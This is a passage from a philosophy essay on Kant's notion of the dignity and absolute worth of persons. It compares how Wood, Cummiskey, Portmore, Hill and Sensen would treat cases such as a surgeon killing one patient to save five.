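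These two arguments work against anyone who takes absolute worth to be the value of a result, but Wood does not take it that way. Like Bader, he holds that the value of something we might produce cannot be the ground of a categorical imperative, so he can explain as easily as Bader why happiness is missing from the list. He can also point to 4:428, where Kant writes of something "whose existence in itself had an absolute worth". Kant attributes worth there to an existing thing, and a few lines later he contrasts it with the conditional worth of the objects we desire. Bader has to read "worth" in the phrase about the end in itself as the name of a standing, which is less natural. A definition of "good" in a book published three years later does not show that Kant was using "worth" in that special sense.

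The priority of the moral law is a harder problem for Wood. In the second *Critique* Kant insists that we cannot first decide what is good and then derive the law from it (5:62–63). As Bader puts it, something is morally good because we ought to bring it about, not the other way round. If so, the value of humanity cannot be the foundation of morality. Kant seems to say the same at 4:436, where he writes that nothing has any worth except what the law determines for it.

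Wood can reply that Kant is warning against theories that begin with an object of desire, such as pleasure. An end in itself has its worth whatever we desire, so the warning does not apply to it, and at 4:428 Kant says that the ground of a categorical imperative would lie in such an end. On 4:436, Wood notes that Kant goes on to infer that the lawgiving itself must have dignity, and argues that rational beings have the same dignity because they can regard themselves as the law's legislators. This argument makes the worth of persons and the authority of the law inseparable, but it does not show that the worth comes first. Formosa avoids the difficulty by deriving the worth from a principle of reason, but he then has to give up the claim that made the value reading attractive, that the worth of persons explains why the principle binds us.

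Bader's remaining objection is a dilemma about duties. If we ought to promote the value of humanity, the duty to help others becomes too demanding, because we should never pursue our own happiness while we could be doing good. It is also unclear why the duty should be limited to people in need. Perfect duties become too weak, since we would be allowed to use one person to prevent several others from being used. If we ought instead to respect the value of humanity, that explains the perfect duties, but Bader thinks it leaves the imperfect ones without a basis. We can respect only things that exist, and promote only states of affairs. Nothing is both, so no single value could call for both responses.

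The best reply accepts this distinction between things and states of affairs. The woman who drives her neighbor to the hospital respects him and promotes his recovery. These are different objects, but she promotes the recovery because of his worth. Wood makes the general point that results usually have value because they meet the needs of rational beings or contribute to their happiness, so pursuing them shows respect and concern for those beings. One value can therefore support both kinds of duty, provided we promote people's ends as a way of respecting the people. This also helps explain why the duty to help leaves latitude, since someone can value another person without devoting every hour to his projects.

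The reply leaves open what to do when helping some people would require violating another. Wood says that we sometimes need priorities among ways of responding to a value, and that an ethical theory goes wrong if it permits us to violate the value we are promoting. But the claim that rational nature has absolute worth does not by itself imply that not violating it takes priority over promoting it. David Cummiskey agrees that rational nature has a special value and concludes that we should promote it.

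### Exchange and killing

In the exchange case, the agent may not take the innocent person's life or freedom, no matter how much money he could gain or how many people would share in the comfort. Wood would explain this by saying that a person may not be traded for anything that has a price, including money, so raising the offer would make no difference. No duty to help others changes the verdict, since helping them is a way of respecting their worth, and their comfort does not justify treating someone else as an item for sale.

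Whether the surgeon should kill one person to save five depends on how we should respond to the value of persons. If we should only promote that value, and we do so by saving lives, she should kill the one. If we should respect it as Wood describes, saving the five cannot compensate for killing the one, because we may not trade one bearer of dignity for others.

Wood makes a similar point with a case of betrayal. Suppose the US Department of Homeland Security offers a man a large sum to betray a friend, whom it will then torture and detain without trial. If he refuses, several other people will betray their friends in the same way or worse, but if he accepts, they will not have the opportunity. If each betrayal counts as a bad result, he should betray his friend, a conclusion Wood thinks would satisfy only someone "morally bankrupt". The man could give his own betrayals extra weight, but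 that would be arbitrary and rather self-indulgent. His reason not to betray his friend is not that he wants fewer betrayals, just as the surgeon's reason not to kill her healthy patient is not that she wants fewer deaths.

Yet Wood gives no general verdict on lifeboats, runaway trolleys and cases in which someone can save five people only by killing another. He writes that Kantian ethics need not specify a single right answer. A Kantian asks whether the way of reaching the decision respects the rights and dignity of everyone affected, how far it harmonizes their necessary ends, and whether they have all consented or reasonably could. Wood allows that the answers may or may not match those of someone who simply aims at the best consequences.

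This caution fits his view of how we arrive at duties. Since he does not hold that all human life is sacred, he cannot condemn the surgeon merely for killing. He needs an intermediate premise about what this killing expresses, and the details of the case supply it. The surgeon takes the healthy patient's organs without asking, and so treats the patient's body as a stock of parts for other people's use. Refusing to operate expresses nothing comparable about the five, because although the surgeon leaves them without a transplant, she does not use them or their deaths for anything.

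## Whether an absolute value should be maximized

Someone who believes in the absolute worth of persons can still conclude that a surgeon should kill a healthy patient to save several others. Cummiskey (1996) argues in *Kantian consequentialism* that Kant's premises lead to a duty to protect as many rational beings as possible, even by sacrificing an innocent one. He had already written in a 1990 article that Kantian normative theory "does not rule out the sacrifice of the innocent."

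Cummiskey counts a theory as consequentialist if its basic principle directs us to bring about good ends, even if the reasons for adopting that principle are not about good results. Martin Oliveira, who reconstructs the argument in the *Revista de Estudios Kantianos* (2022), compares him to John Harsanyi, an economist who based a consequentialist principle on a hypothetical agreement. Cummiskey bases his on the worth of rational nature.

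### The argument

Kant says that the moral worth of an action does not depend on its results, and many readers think this rules out consequentialism. Cummiskey (1989), in *Consequentialism, Egoism, and the Moral Law*, replies that the claim is about motives. Kant's man who helps others only from duty and someone who enjoys helping both aim at others' happiness, and they differ only in why they adopt that aim. Someone could likewise promote the greatest good because she thinks it right, whether or not she feels inclined to. Cummiskey thinks Kant's real target was a sophisticated egoism, the view that we pursue ends for the pleasure we expect from them.

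If so, Kant's account of moral motivation leaves open what duty requires. Cummiskey turns to the formula of humanity for the answer, and his argument has roughly four steps:

1. Rational nature has unconditional value, while happiness and the other things we choose have only conditional value. Cummiskey takes this from Korsgaard's regress argument.
2. My rational nature has this value on the same ground as yours. Values with the same ground are equal, so all rational beings have equal value. He calls this the "equivalence argument".
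3. The most direct way to treat equal values equally is to promote, as far as possible, the conditions that rational beings need in order to choose, such as life and liberty, and after that their success in achieving the ends they choose.
4. Nothing in the value of rational beings supports a ban on sacrificing one of them when that would save several.

The third step is the least secure because, as Oliveira points out, equal value does not obviously call for maximization. A teacher who values her pupils equally may divide her time evenly among them, even if she could produce more learning by concentrating on the quickest. The claim that maximization is the most direct way to respect equal value does not show that she has failed to respect it.

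### Two tiers of value

Cummiskey ranks the conditions of rational choice strictly above happiness. Gluchman (2018), in *Kant and Consequentialism*, quotes him as saying that it is "simply not acceptable to sacrifice the life or liberty of some" for a net gain in happiness. This is the strict priority model again, in which outcomes are compared first by their effect on persons, and by welfare only if that effect is tied. Suppose the surgeon could kill the healthy patient to entertain a million people. Killing her would score (−1, 1,000,000) and sparing her (0, 0), so the surgeon must spare her, however large the audience.

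When five patients need a healthy patient's organs, the surgeon must kill her, since (−1, 0) is better than (−5, 0). Differences in welfare cannot change this. Even if she has 10,000 units of happiness ahead of her and the five have almost none, killing her comes to about (−1, −10,000), which is still better than (−5, 0).

Happiness has value only on a condition that rational nature supplies, so it cannot outweigh rational nature. This ranking does not protect her from being sacrificed for the five patients, because their worth does not depend on hers in the same way. Their lives belong to the same tier as her own, and there are more of them.

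Dean (2000), in *Cummiskey's Kantian Consequentialism*, mentions a doubt about whether Cummiskey's theory is consequentialist at all, since it maximizes the conditions of rational agency rather than rational agency itself. Because of this difference, nobody has a duty to produce as many rational beings as possible, but the theory still requires the killing.

The theory also makes severe demands on the person who dies. According to Oliveira, Cummiskey calls it a "spartan" Kantianism. It requires us to promote other people's happiness unless we would lose a comparable amount of our own. It also requires us to give up our liberty or life if doing so protects enough of what others need as rational beings, so the healthy patient ought to volunteer.

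### Mere means, perfect duties and force

The surgeon seems to use the healthy patient merely as a means. Gluchman reports Cummiskey's reply that the formula of humanity forbids using people for subjective ends, which depend on the agent's inclinations, whereas protecting rational beings is an objective end. Cummiskey argues that in a long war, it is not clear why a Kantian could not sacrifice some innocent people if this would save many more.

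Kant's phrase "no other end" at 4:428 counts against Cummiskey, since it makes no exception for objective ends. Cummiskey can accept this, because his claim is about what follows from Kant's arguments, whatever Kant concluded from them.

Another Kantian objection is that the duty not to kill takes priority because it is perfect, while the duty to help is imperfect. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, answers that this priority is "exactly what needs to be shown and not just assumed". He argues that latitude in how to fulfill a duty does not make the duty weaker. If ten people are in danger and a rescuer can save only three, she may have to choose which three, but her duty to save three is just as strong. Kant's definition of a perfect duty gives Cummiskey some support, since it rules out only exceptions in favor of inclination, and the surgeon is not acting on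 an inclination when she tries to save five lives.

A defender of the priority could say that an imperfect duty never requires a specific act, so it cannot require a killing. Cummiskey replies that some duties to help may be perfect. The only person near a drowning child surely has to do something specific. But even if the surgeon has a perfect duty to help her five patients, it does not follow that she may use any means to do so.

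Cummiskey has more difficulty justifying force, because even if the healthy patient ought to give up her organs, the surgeon may have no right to take them. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that every human being has an innate right to freedom, meaning independence from constraint by another's choice (6:237). Cummiskey argues that nobody can force us to care about others, but that others can force us to act for their benefit, so beneficence can be treated as an enforceable duty. Oliveira objects that when Kant says others can compel my actions, he may mean only that force is possible, not that it is legitimate. Cummiskey could count freedom as a condition of rational choice and weigh it against five lives, but Kant regards it as a right that each person has against everyone else. Someone who accepts such a right can agree that five deaths are worse than one and still deny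 that the surgeon has any authority over another person's body.

### Nozick's remark and Korsgaard's reply

Nozick remarks that Kant did not tell us to minimize the use of humanity simply as a means. This remark distinguishes a goal from what Nozick calls a *side constraint*, a limit on what we may do in pursuit of any goal. Portmore quotes Nozick's rationale in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*. Nozick argues that there are only separate people, with no larger being who gains when one of them suffers for others, and says of the person sacrificed that "his is the only life he has". This is an objection to Cummiskey's fourth step because it grounds the ban on using people simply as a means in something about persons themselves.

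The minimizing command differs from both Cummiskey's principle and Kant's. In the killing case, the threat to the five patients is a disease, which does not use anyone. Killing the healthy patient would be the only use of a person, so the minimizing command requires the surgeon to refuse. Now suppose that the five are hostages, and that five gunmen will each murder one of them for money unless the surgeon kills the healthy patient. Refusing leads to five uses and killing to one, so the command requires her to kill. Cummiskey's principle requires her to kill in both cases because fewer people die, while Kant's formula, on the usual reading, requires her to refuse in both.

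Cummiskey can answer that if using a person is wrong because of her value, it seems irrational to refuse to use one person when using her would prevent five such uses. Oliveira thinks that this seems irrational only if we assess an act from outside, by the state in which it leaves the world. Kant begins with the free agent deciding what to do, and the gunmen's killings are not among her options. This plausibly explains why Kant did not write the minimizing command. But the surgeon can foresee the murders and prevent them, so she still needs a reason to think that preventing them matters less than not killing.

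Korsgaard disputes the third step in a reply to Cummiskey that Gluchman quotes. She denies that Kant starts with a general duty to promote the good and then restricts it. In her view, we have a duty to help people because helping them is a mark of respect for their humanity, and treating them justly and honestly is another aspect of the same respect. The surgeon then has a duty to each of the five but no duty to minimize deaths. Cummiskey would ask why respect for the healthy patient should take priority over respect for the five. Korsgaard has to answer that helping the five counts as respect only if the surgeon uses permissible means, so she still has to show that killing the healthy patient is impermissible.

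Krueger notes in *Moral Proofs Revisited* that Korsgaard appears to allow killing an innocent person in a case devised by Bernard Williams. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, but will release nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, the man he would have shot dies anyway, so shooting him leaves no captive worse off. By contrast, a healthy patient whom a surgeon could kill to save others would live if the surgeon did nothing. Allowing Jim to shoot therefore doesn't commit Korsgaard to adding up lives, or to letting the surgeon kill.

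### Whether the value comes first

Dean mainly objects to the order of Cummiskey's argument. Cummiskey first establishes that rational nature is valuable and then asks how a rational agent should respond to it. Dean argues that for Kant, having value means being the object of some kind of rational choice. If he is right, we have to know what a rational agent would choose before we can say what the value of persons requires, so we cannot measure that value first and then use it to justify the killing. The objection therefore applies to the first step as Cummiskey understands it, though Dean notes that much of that step resembles Korsgaard's argument.

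Cummiskey could answer with the argument of his later article on Korsgaard, where he accepts that moral ends must emerge from correct deliberation. Kant thought that two ends do, our own perfection and the happiness of others, so there may be ends that every rational agent must promote as effectively as possible. It also wouldn't be self-defeating for everyone to adopt a consequentialist principle, since universal adoption would promote the good further. But this shows only that rational agents *might* choose to maximize. Cummiskey himself concludes that the question is open, which is much less than the book's argument requires. Dean's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that Kant's premises lead to consequentialism, but it doesn't settle whether a rational surgeon would refuse.

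### Whether persons are interchangeable

In a *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* critical notice of David Cummiskey's *Kantian Consequentialism*, Weinstock (2000) objects to inferring a duty to save more people from the value of each person. He argues that sacrificing one person to save two makes sense only if it does not matter which individuals exist, so long as there are as many as possible. But then sacrificing someone to bring two new people into existence should be just as good. Cummiskey rules this out by counting only effects on particular persons, a restriction Weinstock considers ad hoc.

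Cummiskey has a good reply. The two people who already exist can each be killed or saved, while failing to create someone deprives nobody of anything. Likewise, a duty to keep one's promises does not require making extra promises just to keep them. A surgeon can therefore regard each patient as irreplaceable and still think she has a stronger reason to save five than one. The remaining objection is that, if she kills a healthy patient to save the five, she treats their gain as compensation for that patient's death, although the healthy patient receives none of it.

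A recent argument offers Cummiskey some support on this point. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, summarizes a paper by Kacper Kowalczyk in which three people are hidden in three suitcases. One suitcase is above a railway track, and pushing it off would kill the person inside but stop a train from killing the other two. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase. If each person is equally likely to be in any of them, each has a two-thirds chance of survival if the agent pushes and a one-third chance if he does not. With six people, as in the killing case, the chances are five-sixths and one-sixth. Pushing is therefore in each person's interest, and this conclusion doesn't depend on adding their lives together.

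In the surgeon's case, everyone knows who is healthy. The healthy patient will certainly survive if the surgeon refuses and certainly die if the surgeon goes ahead. Even if the patient had once been ignorant of this, her ignorance would not amount to consent. But someone who would push a closed suitcase but not an open one has to explain why learning a name should mean that two people die instead of one.

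### A restriction with a consequentialist structure

Portmore tries to keep the consequentialist structure while rejecting Cummiskey's verdict. He says an agent treats someone as a mere means if he treats her as a means without her free and informed consent, and she can reasonably refuse consent. She can reasonably refuse if she threatens nobody and has at least as much at stake as any other individual. So nobody may give Juan a severe headache to spare several people mild ones, but Juan cannot reasonably refuse a headache that would save several people's lives. The healthy patient can refuse because she has as much at stake as each of the five, namely her life. Adding more patients would not change this, because the comparison is between individuals.

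It is a separate question whether the ban on treating people as mere means is absolute, because a side constraint can include a threshold. In one of Portmore's illustrations, killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 lives, and risking her death requires proportionately fewer. An act with a one-half chance of killing her would be permissible to save 500 people, but not 499. By the same rule, the surgeon could expose a bystander to a 1 in 200 risk of death to save five patients, but could not kill the bystander to save them.

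Portmore prefers to explain the ban by what the agent ought to want. On his view, an act is permissible unless the agent ought to prefer the prospect of some alternative. People should not always prefer the impersonally better outcome. Portmore should want his daughter saved, for example, even if saving a stranger would be slightly better overall. Similarly, an agent should care more about not breaking her own promises than about reducing the number that people break. He calls this structure, combined with a Kantian theory of value, "Kantsequentialism".

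Some invented weights show how this works in the killing case. Suppose the surgeon should give a murder of her own the same weight as 1,000 deaths from disease, and a murder by someone else the same weight as two. Killing then has a weight of 1,000. Refusing has a weight of 5 if the patients are ill and 10 if gunmen threaten them, so she should refuse either way. She should kill if the healthy patient's organs could somehow supply a cure for 2,000 people, or if she would otherwise murder five people herself next year, which would have a weight of 5,000.

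| View | Five die of disease | Gunmen murder five | Surgeon murders five later | 2,000 die of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummiskey's principle | Kill | Kill | Kill | Kill |
| Minimizing the use of persons | Refuse | Kill | Kill | Refuse |
| Absolute side constraint | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Side constraint with a threshold of 1,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | May kill |
| Portmore's structure with these weights | Refuse | Refuse | Kill | Kill |

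Portmore claims that his theory is simpler than one with side constraints. Someone who breaks a trivial promise to save a life should still regret breaking it, so even a believer in side constraints must accept that keeping our promises should be one of our ends. Once we have such ends and give them the right weights, he argues, separate constraints are unnecessary.

Wood would call the extra weight on one's own killings arbitrary and self-indulgent. Portmore can reply that it comes from a duty to respect people and their capacity to set their own ends. But a finite weight is hard to reconcile with Portmore's own description of dignity as something we may not trade away, "not even for more dignity", because if 2,000 lives outweigh the wrong of killing one person, that wrong has something very like a price.

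He notes that a consequentialist could give the end of not murdering strict priority over every other end. The surgeon would then refuse even when 2,000 lives are at stake. But if her end is to commit as few murders as possible over her lifetime, she must still kill one person today to stop herself from killing five next year. She can refuse only if her end is not to murder anyone *now*. The worth of the six people does not explain why today's murder should matter more to her than next year's.

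## Dignity as a limit on deliberation in the kingdom of ends

Thomas Hill, an American philosopher who began writing on Kant's ethics in the early 1970s, approaches cases like the surgeon's through rules. He imagines people who all hold persons above price and asks which rules about killing they could justify to one another. On his reading, dignity limits the reasons they may give. He does not ask which outcome contains the most value, or how heavily the surgeon should count her own killings.

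Hill set out the method in "The Kingdom of Ends" (1972) and an account of dignity in "Humanity as an End in Itself" (1980). Both papers reappear in his collection *Dignity and Practical Reason in Kant's Moral Theory* (1992). According to Wood's review of the collection, Hill plays down the test of whether we can will our maxims as universal laws and relies instead on the formula of humanity, which he calls the "dignity principle", and on the kingdom of ends.

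Hill emphasizes the opening words of Kant's distinction, "In the kingdom of ends" (4:434). Kant conceives of this kingdom by abstracting from the personal differences between rational beings and from the content of their private ends (4:433). Hill turns that abstraction into a procedure for choosing moral rules, in which all members share the authority to make them. *All Kings in the Kingdom of Ends?* supports him on shared authority, since it rejects the interpretation that reserves sovereignty in the kingdom for God.

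In *The Kingdom of Ends as an Ideal and a Constraint on Moral Legislation*, Hill (2020) calls his proposal "broadly Kantian" and does not offer it as a strict interpretation. For instance, Hill thinks legislators in a kingdom of ends could permit a lie to a murderer to save a friend, which Kant refused to allow.

### A worth without amounts

In his Tanner Lectures, *Respect for Humanity* (1994), Hill describes dignity as an "unconditional and nonquantitative value". It is unconditional because everyone with the potential capacities of a moral agent has it, whatever their rank, talents or moral record.

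Hill (2007), in *The Importance of Moral Rules and Principles*, explains that because dignity is "nonquantitative", people facing hard choices cannot justify them by claiming that two persons are worth twice as much as one, or a hundred persons ten times as much as ten. This form of the "no sum" claim applies to justifications, so someone may still have another reason for making the same choice.

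Hill also says that dignity is fundamentally a requirement of "attitude and policy", not a rule for specific acts. In one of his examples, a spy working against an oppressive regime joins its supporters in shouting racial insults at a victim. She does this to keep her cover a little longer, so that she can send information that will save the victim and others. Such insults normally deny a person's dignity outright. Hill thinks the spy may be justified, because the concern for humanity that rules out mockery also explains why she joins in. An observer who saw only the act could not tell whether she respected the victim.

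The right attitude involves more than restraint. Hill mentions working to reform institutions that degrade people and showing others through ordinary courtesies that we take them seriously.

In the 2020 essay he rejects his earlier claim that the legislators are motivated by a commitment to human dignity, because dignity is a status that their own rules define. A judge's dignity consists in the powers, privileges and duties of the office, and human dignity similarly consists in how moral principles require us to treat human beings and require human beings to act. He now thinks the legislators are motivated by a commitment to humanity, our rational and moral capacities, as an end in itself.

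The correction removes a circularity, since legislators could hardly consult a status that does not exist until they have chosen the rules. But Hill still bases the status on the "special value of our humanity", so he has to explain how that value guides the choice of rules without becoming a quantity to maximize.

### What the legislators may count as a reason

In Hill's model, a rule binds a person only if the others can justify it to her when she too takes up the legislators' point of view. A legislator therefore may not support a rule because it suits his own tastes or favors his group, or merely because tradition or a religious authority endorses it. He also may not defend it by adding up the worth of the people it would save. Unlike rule-utilitarians, who also choose rules from a legislator's standpoint, Hill's legislators do not simply choose the rules that produce the most total welfare.

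The legislators keep the interests that Hill thinks any rational human being has. These are interests in staying alive, having the freedom and opportunity to pursue one's own ends, avoiding severe pain and, more controversially, living with others on terms that respect everyone's rational capacities. The legislators also have some reason to promote people's happiness, and they may take into account that people differ. A cellist may not defend a rule by arguing that it would be good for cellists, but she may point out that many people have some project without which they would hardly care to live.

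Hill gets from this procedure to particular protections in roughly four steps:

1. Each legislator accepts that every person's reasonable will shares the final authority over the rules. Hill calls this a "thin" idea of humanity as an end in itself.
2. On reflection, people typically care more about life, freedom, security, self-respect and the respect of others than about their passing concerns. They also think that they have a legitimate claim to these things.
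3. A legislator who insists on protection for herself must grant the same protection to everyone else.
4. The legislators will therefore adopt rules that protect these things for everyone, at least as a strong presumption.

Hill acknowledges that the second step is a contingent claim about what people care about. This step also helps explain why many of his protections have limits. He says that people give respect a high priority, and adds in a note that he has not said "absolute priority".

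The legislators first choose rules for a world in which everyone agrees and complies. They then revise those rules for a world like ours, where even conscientious people disagree and many others break the rules. The resulting system has several kinds of principle.

| Kind of principle | Hill's examples | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive principle | Follow the rules that legislators in a kingdom of ends would endorse | None |
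| Absolute rules | No genocide, murder, slavery, torture or rape | Arguably none |
| Inherent presumptions of dignity | Do not deceive, coerce or manipulate people, or deprive them of life or liberty | Some, in an imperfect world |
| Derivative rules | No incest, even between consenting adults | Possibly none, depending on facts about human psychology |

Killing falls under both the absolute rules, as murder, and the presumptions, as depriving someone of life. Hill glosses murder as "the intentional taking of a human life". He cannot mean that every such killing is wrong, because he permits lethal self-defense. If the absolute rule covers only unjustified killings, the legislators still have to decide which killings are unjustified.

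### Terrorists and hostages

In *Making exceptions without abandoning the principle*, Hill (1991) tests the method on a problem that many people thought Kantian ethics could not handle. He assumes that terrorists who threaten the lives of innocent hostages are in the wrong, and asks what others may do in response. He first argues from the dignity principle that a Kantian can allow exceptions to rules against killing. He then uses the legislative model to work through harder cases, first responses that endanger innocent people and then the intentional sacrifice of innocent people to prevent terrorism.

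Hill returns to the subject in the 2020 essay and applies the model to a case in which terrorists are massacring innocent people with chemical weapons. A carefully targeted bombing would stop them. It would kill the terrorists and might also kill bystanders.

The legislators begin with a strong presumption against the bombing, because killing is directly opposed to what anyone who values humanity would want. The danger to bystanders strengthens this presumption. Hill says it would admit no exceptions in a perfect world. But the legislators are choosing rules for a world where some people commit massacres, and a rule against all killing would forbid killing the attackers even when stopping a massacre required it.

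So they ask whether they could justify an exception to everyone it affects. Hill imagines all the non-terrorists assessing their own risks, and concludes that it would be rational and reasonable for them to endorse the bombing. He thinks even the terrorists would arguably have to concede that the bombing was right, if they could set aside their ideology and narrow interests.

The terrorists are among the people to whom the others owe a justification, because nobody forfeits all respect. Hill defends this claim in the Tanner Lectures with the same model. Legislators considering a rule of forfeiture would know that courts make mistakes, that luck affects who turns to crime, and that utter contempt for offenders has in practice meant branding, public humiliation and heads on pikes. They would not want to risk such treatment for themselves or for anyone else. But a defender can respect an attacker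 and still kill him in self-defense, provided this is absolutely necessary and the defender would have preferred him to retreat peacefully.

Hill therefore allows people to kill an aggressor in self-defense. He arguably allows them, in extreme circumstances, to bomb people carrying out a massacre, even if this puts bystanders' lives at risk. He also thinks that a just war can require a would-be pacifist to kill. None of these permissions covers intentionally killing someone who threatens nobody.

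Hill denies that the bombing puts a price on the people it kills, because "the very concerns for humanity" behind the ban on killing also justify the exception. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a district has 1,000 inhabitants and that the terrorists will kill 200 of them. Bombing would stop the attack but kill five inhabitants, and nobody can tell which. Each inhabitant then has a 20 percent chance of dying without the bombing and a 0.5 percent chance with it. Each therefore has her own reason to accept the bombing, and nobody has to claim that 200 persons are worth more than five. Hill adds that violating a presumption is always regrettable in some respect, even when we must do it. Paying a fair price for something gives the buyer no reason for that kind of regret.

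### Whether the procedure settles hard cases

Hill says only that the bombing is "arguably" justified, and a critic may doubt that his legislators could settle any question people did not already agree on. Two legislators could agree that persons are above price and still disagree about how much danger to bystanders is too much.

In *Moral Construction as a Task*, Hill (2007) treats defending basic principles and deriving specific principles from them as separate questions. The critic's doubt is about the derivation. Hill answers partly that the derivation takes place in stages. The legislators first consider what holds for any rational agents who share certain essential features with us, then take account of general facts about human life, such as our mortality and fallibility, and only later turn to particular circumstances. He expects the most abstract principles to be somewhat indeterminate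 and to have more exceptions than Kant suggested. He adds that applying any set of rules takes judgment, because we cannot keep giving rules for interpreting rules forever.

This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a formula, but it does not help when careful people reach the last stage and still disagree. Hill therefore lowers the aim of the procedure in such cases. Legislators who knew how often people disagree would tell them to look for common ground, listen to other cultures and admit that they might be wrong. If the disagreement persisted, each person should act on the principles she honestly judges to be the most plausible candidates for being justifiable to all. Hill calls this a standard of conscientiousness and distinguishes it from moral truth. He even allows that there may be no fact about which of several candidates is best.

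Hill's standard is a reasonable way to judge people who have to decide, but it offers little protection to the people they act on. Two surgeons might deliberate with equal care, and one might decide to kill the healthy patient while the other decides to spare her. Both would be conscientious by Hill's standard.

Hill's treatment of a different uncertainty suggests a way to break such ties. We do not know whether sociopaths lack all capacity for morality, so we risk a mistake however we treat them. Hill argues that denying respect where it is due is generally worse than granting it where it is not, and concludes that we should presume it is due. A surgeon who reasoned this way would leave the healthy patient alone. But the argument is weaker in her case. Too much respect for a sociopath might only waste our scruples, as Hill puts it, whereas if the surgeon's caution is a mistake, five people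 die because of it.

### Whether weighing returns in the choice of rules

Someone like Cummiskey could accept Hill's view that the worth of persons does not come in amounts and still question how the legislators assess risks. In the district with 1,000 inhabitants, the rule that each person should prefer for her own sake is also the rule under which the fewest people die. This is always true when everyone has an equal chance of dying. If legislators may reason in this way, they seem to reach the same results as they would by adding up lives, even though they describe their method differently.

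The coincidence ends when people know where the danger lies. Suppose that the five who would die are a family living beside the terrorists' base, and that the chemical weapons would never reach them. The bombing raises their risk of death from zero to certainty. They can accept it for their own sake only if they think as legislators who do not yet know where they will live. Hill's model allows this, since his legislators reflect on general policies before they are involved in any particular case. But someone could use the same reasoning to argue that surgeons may kill one healthy patient to save five. That rule improves everyone's chances as long as nobody knows who will be healthy, as with the closed suitcases.

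In *How to Respect Someone's Dignity*, an essay in the same volume as Hill's, Sensen makes a related objection to theories of hypothetical consent. A fully rational person might consent to being pushed off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Most actual people would not, so pushing someone because she would consent if fully rational would usually overrule her actual will. Sensen adds a dilemma. If the ideal conditions for consent are not moral ones, it is unclear why they should produce a moral result. If they are moral, they need support from a moral standard that does not depend on consent.

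Hill can accept the second half of the dilemma, because he takes his conditions from the categorical imperative. His legislators are committed from the start to humanity in each person as an end in itself, unlike self-interested bargainers who simply know too little to favor themselves. That commitment excludes some rules that would appeal to people who thought only about their chances.

In a variation on the exchange case, a rule lets the authorities kill one person, chosen by lot, whenever this would make a million others more comfortable. Each person's risk of death is about one in a million, and people accept risks of that size on long car journeys. If only risk counted, everyone might have reason to vote for the rule. Hill's legislators cannot vote for it, because it treats comfort as a replacement for a life. They can still allow driving, because drivers do not need anyone to die to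 reach their destinations.

The critic is therefore right that numbers and risks return when the legislators choose rules. Hill's legislators would hardly permit the bombing if it killed more bystanders than the terrorists were going to kill. But they compare what people stand to lose, not what people are worth, and they consider only rules that treat nobody as replaceable. Rule-utilitarianism, by contrast, allows any rule that produces enough welfare. However, the legislators' deliberation cannot justify the protection against being killed for other people's comfort, because that protection comes from a commitment they bring to it.

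### Exchange and killing

Hill forbids trading one person's dignity for the comfort of many. He finds it hardest to imagine exceptions to rules such as the prohibitions of murder for profit and enslavement for sexual gratification. The legislators have reason to promote happiness, so the comfort of many people counts for something with them. But Hill holds that each person's status limits how others may treat her, even in pursuit of good ends, so the number of people who benefit makes no difference.

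The killing case is harder because life is at stake on both sides. Hill cannot settle it by saying that the surgeon would be breaking a perfect duty to fulfill an imperfect one, because Hill, like Cummiskey, doubts that Kant had adequate grounds for giving perfect duties absolute priority. Nor can he settle it by calling the killing murder, since the legislators have yet to decide whether it is justified.

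Hill's account of exceptions gives him a better argument. He holds that the presumption against taking life has no exceptions in a perfect world, meaning one where everyone conforms to moral principles. People in such a world would still fall ill and need transplants. If the surgeon may not kill a healthy patient there, it is hard to see why she may do so in our world, since her case involves no wrongdoing. The five are dying of disease, and the healthy patient threatens nobody. In Hill's bombing case, by contrast, the legislators make an exception because some people are massacring others.

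A critic could still ask why legislators in a perfect world would reject a transplant rule that improved everyone's chances of survival. Hill would have to answer that they also want to live on terms of mutual respect. The rule would make each person's body available to any five strangers who needed its parts, whether or not she agreed, so legislators who care about more than survival have a strong reason to refuse it. Hill also follows David Hume in thinking that shared rules are valuable partly because they assure us of what others will do, and patients could not trust surgeons who were allowed to kill them.

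So the surgeon should refuse, though on Hill's theory this conclusion is less certain than the verdict on exchange. It is less certain still if gunmen will murder five hostages unless she kills the healthy patient. The gunmen's wrongdoing gives the legislators a reason to consider an exception, and they would have to decide whether they could justify to everyone, including the person who would die, the intentional sacrifice of an innocent person.

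## Dignity as elevation or moral status rather than value

Hill treats human dignity as a status that moral rules define, but the legislators in his account still begin from the special value of humanity. Oliver Sensen, a Kant scholar at Tulane University, thinks Kant never needed such a value. On his reading, reason commands us to respect one another, and "dignity" is Kant's word for the elevation of one thing over another. Ralf Bader agrees that dignity is not a value, but he gives it a role in Kant's theory that Sensen does not.

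### Two paradigms of dignity

In *Kant on Human Dignity*, Sensen (2011) contrasts a contemporary paradigm of dignity with a traditional one. On the contemporary paradigm, dignity is a value inherent in every human being, and this value is why we must respect people and why they have rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) affirms everyone's "inherent dignity", and people often name Kant as the philosopher behind such statements.

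Sensen places Kant in the traditional paradigm, which he reconstructs from Cicero, Pope Leo the Great and the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola. Bacin lists the four features Sensen finds in it:

- Dignity is a higher position and not a separate property of whoever holds it.
- It has two stages, an ability and the proper development of that ability.
- It gives its holder duties, not rights.
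- These are primarily duties to oneself.

Cicero, for example, thought that human beings stand above cattle because they can develop themselves through study and reflection, and that sensual pleasure is therefore unworthy of them. Someone who lives for food and wine still has the initial dignity, because he has this ability, but he fails to realize it.

The history of the word gives Sensen some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, neither the English word nor its Latin and French counterparts had a stable use for the unearned worth of all persons until about 1830 to 1850. Samuel Johnson's dictionary (1755) defined dignity as "rank of elevation". Stephen Darwall argues that human dignity in Cicero is a standard to live up to, not a basis for claims against other people. This evidence is indirect because Kant wrote in German, but it makes it risky to assume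 that he meant dignity in the Universal Declaration's sense.

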